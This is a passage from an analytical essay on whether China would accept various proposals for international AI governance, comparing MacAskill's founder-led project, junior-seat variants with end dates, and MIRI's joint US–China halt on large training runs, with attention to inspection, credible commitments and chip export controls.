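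China has let international inspectors into declared factories while guarding its military sites, but civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate. The same chips can train a chatbot and analyse satellite pictures on the same day. An inspector who can tell which is happening may also learn how the model works, and a map of China's data centres would be useful to an enemy in a war. A complete declaration would also be embarrassing, because it would include chips smuggled in past American controls. Washington would probably have to promise an amnesty to get an honest count.

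Inspection is still possible. Inspectors from a neutral body could look for large training runs and report nothing else, and both countries could accept the same procedure. But in MacAskill's proposal the founders control the organisation that inspects, so China would have little reason to believe that the inspectors would keep what they saw to themselves.

### Why promises of later benefits are hard to believe

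MacAskill and Amodei would both offer China a share in the benefits of advanced AI if it holds back now. But the project would deliver most of these benefits after it no longer needed China's cooperation.

Suppose the project owes China benefits worth *B*, and China could do harm worth *P* if the project withheld them. A purely self-interested project delivers the benefits as long as *P* is greater than *B*. Today *P* is considerable, since China could restart its own frontier training, withhold minerals or compete for customers. As the project pulls ahead, *B* grows because AI is producing more wealth, and *P* shrinks because China's own models matter less. The promise is therefore weakest when the benefits are largest. The commitment not to use AI against China's sovereignty weakens in the same way, and Beijing would value that commitment more than any dividend.

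The US might keep a promise it could safely break, partly to protect its reputation with its other partners. But Beijing would want something firmer than goodwill, because it has watched Congress delay an IMF reform that cost America almost nothing, and has seen importing countries find substitutes for an anti-dumping clause that Beijing thought would expire.

The simplest remedy is to give China the benefits early. Chips that reach Chinese data centres this year are worth having whatever happens later. But the United States would then bear the risk that China takes the chips and leaves, so the two sides would have to trade in small instalments, such as one shipment for every few months of verified restraint. Instalments work well while both sides expect the exchange to go on for a long time but badly near the end, and neither government would know when AGI was about to arrive.

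Another remedy is to preserve China's power to retaliate. MIRI worries that an agreement that doesn't eliminate AI chips would let a cheater race ahead quickly. But those chips would also protect China as a junior member, because it could restart its training if the founders broke their word. The project could also give China one of the encrypted pieces of its models, but that piece would have to be required to unlock them. Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, the founders could unlock the models without it.

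### A non-founder's seat with minority votes

China might accept the seat in MacAskill's draft for the same reasons it joined Intelsat and Galileo. It would pay for access and know-how in an organisation that others controlled. It would get frontier chips when Washington has closed off most other routes to them, and Taiwan would not be a founder. The training ceiling applies to any country in good standing, whether or not it takes the seat, so a government that had already decided to accept the ceiling would lose little by also taking the votes.

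The case for a refusal is stronger. Whenever China joined somebody else's project, it kept its own laboratories and satellites, which it could not do here. It would have no veto, and the US could lower the ceiling after China had let its frontier teams go. Joining would also embarrass Xi in front of WAICO's members. Beijing would very probably reject these terms, though it might make a counteroffer, most obviously that any change to the ceiling should need China's consent. That would reduce the founders' flexibility but leave them in charge of the project.

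Washington is very unlikely to make the offer at present. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule, says it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so the officials who would negotiate China's entry have just tightened the controls that membership would loosen. Kulacki writes that cooperation with China is "anathema" to many people in the American government and AI industry. The objection also extends to multilateral commitments. *Sino-centric Multilateralism* (Ng, 2026) notes that the US has left several multilateral agreements and organisations since 2025. MacAskill's project would be a new one, with a treaty for the Senate to approve.

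### Benefits without a seat

Good standing would appeal to Beijing because, unlike membership, it would not require China to sign anything. China could announce a limit on its training in its own words and present it as a responsible decision by a great power. It did something similar when it copied the missile group's rules without joining, and again in 2025 when it gave up new special treatment at the WTO. If a serious accident turned international opinion against large training runs, such a limit would be fairly easy to defend at home.

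But China would then take on the plan's heaviest obligation without a vote or the right to buy frontier chips, and most of what it got in return would come later. The penalty for refusing, a halt to AI-related trade, is also a weaker threat now because Washington has already stopped much of the trade that China would miss most.

Beijing would most likely accept only the parts it liked. It might make a voluntary pledge on dangerous training, trade with the project where it could, and refuse foreign verification. The founders would have to decide whether a pledge they could not check was enough for good standing, and their monopoly would be a reason to decide that it wasn't.

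This is still easier for Washington to offer than a seat. No Chinese official would sit on a board or see the project's plans, and the president could loosen some controls without asking Congress. Paying China a share of the profits would be harder, because few members of Congress would probably defend dividends for a country whose companies they are trying to keep away from American chips.

### A junior seat with end dates

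The best argument for setting fixed end dates on the unequal terms is that the offer would then resemble the WTO deal. The American safeguard against Chinese goods and the textile limits both lapsed on time. Intelsat's founders also ended the American majority within nine years. If China's votes rose automatically on dates in the charter, without another decision by Congress, Beijing could tell its public that it was accepting a few years of unequal treatment on the way to equality.

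The drafters would have to choose carefully which limits expired. They could easily include an end date for China's smaller vote, but ending the training ceiling would defeat the plan, because the project exists to be the only place where frontier training happens. If the ceiling stays, so does China's main grievance, even if its vote grows. China might accept the ceiling if, by the time its vote had grown, it could block changes to the ceiling and send its own engineers to work on the project's models.

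The dates also have to come early enough. China could tolerate a fifteen-year wait for better treatment of its bicycles and steel, but an equal vote in 2036 is worth little if the project builds AGI in 2030. Chinese negotiators would therefore want a short schedule, perhaps two or three years. After their experience with section 15, they would also want the charter to state exactly what replaces each clause when it ends.

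Of the three junior offers, China is most likely to accept this one. It would probably still refuse, because WTO membership, unlike this offer, gave China an equal vote from the first day and didn't require it to stop developing anything. Washington would like this offer less than MacAskill's version for the same reasons that Beijing would like it more. Under an automatic schedule, the US could no longer threaten to withhold equality, and it would be promising to share control of the world's most powerful technology at a time when it might be far ahead.

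### Joint leadership

MIRI's draft removes the question of rank. The US and China would be the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and they could add other powerful states later. Nobody would build frontier AI. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. That limit is one-thousandth of MacAskill's and below what DeepSeek used for R1. A technical body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and states that stayed out would get no AI chips. MIRI expects the halt to last for decades if necessary, because it thinks nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe.

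This offer does better than the others under both theories. China would have the status of a co-founder, and Larson and Shevchenko advise giving China more responsibility in return for shared leadership. It would also have a veto in practice, because a council of two cannot decide much unless both agree. A halt might suit the country that is behind. A freeze on AI would leave the US with a lead of some months, whereas a freeze on nuclear weapons would leave it with six times as many warheads. The AI freeze would also stop the US advantage in chips from turning into a much bigger lead. China signed the test ban, the nearest precedent, when it was further behind in nuclear weapons than it is now in AI. The draft's promise is also easier to believe than MacAskill's, because neither country would be building a decisive lead it might later use.

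Beijing could still refuse. Even equal inspection would be very intrusive, with inspectors watching chips all day and questioning researchers. The ban would reach well below the frontier and stop Chinese companies from training successors to the models now winning them customers abroad. Chinese experts are also wary of a duopoly. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua insists that cooperation between the two countries is not meant to create a "G2", and expects verification and a lack of trust to hold back even talks on AI and nuclear weapons. A council of two would contradict what Xi has told the developing world, although China's veto on the UN Security Council already does.

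So China would more plausibly agree to this than to any junior seat, provided its leaders come to fear superintelligence roughly as much as MIRI does. Without that fear, they would have no reason to give up so much, and there is little sign of it. MIRI wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

This is also the offer Washington is least likely to make. MIRI admits that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that the political will for it does not exist. Chinese inspectors, or international ones answering partly to Beijing, would need the same access to American data centres that Americans had to Chinese ones. A president who opposes global rules on AI would have to ask the Senate to approve this while American companies were ahead.

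MIRI's answer is to start with much smaller steps, such as transparency and confidence-building measures, and add the limits as governments become more alarmed. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is one such step, and it doesn't require either country to stop training anything.
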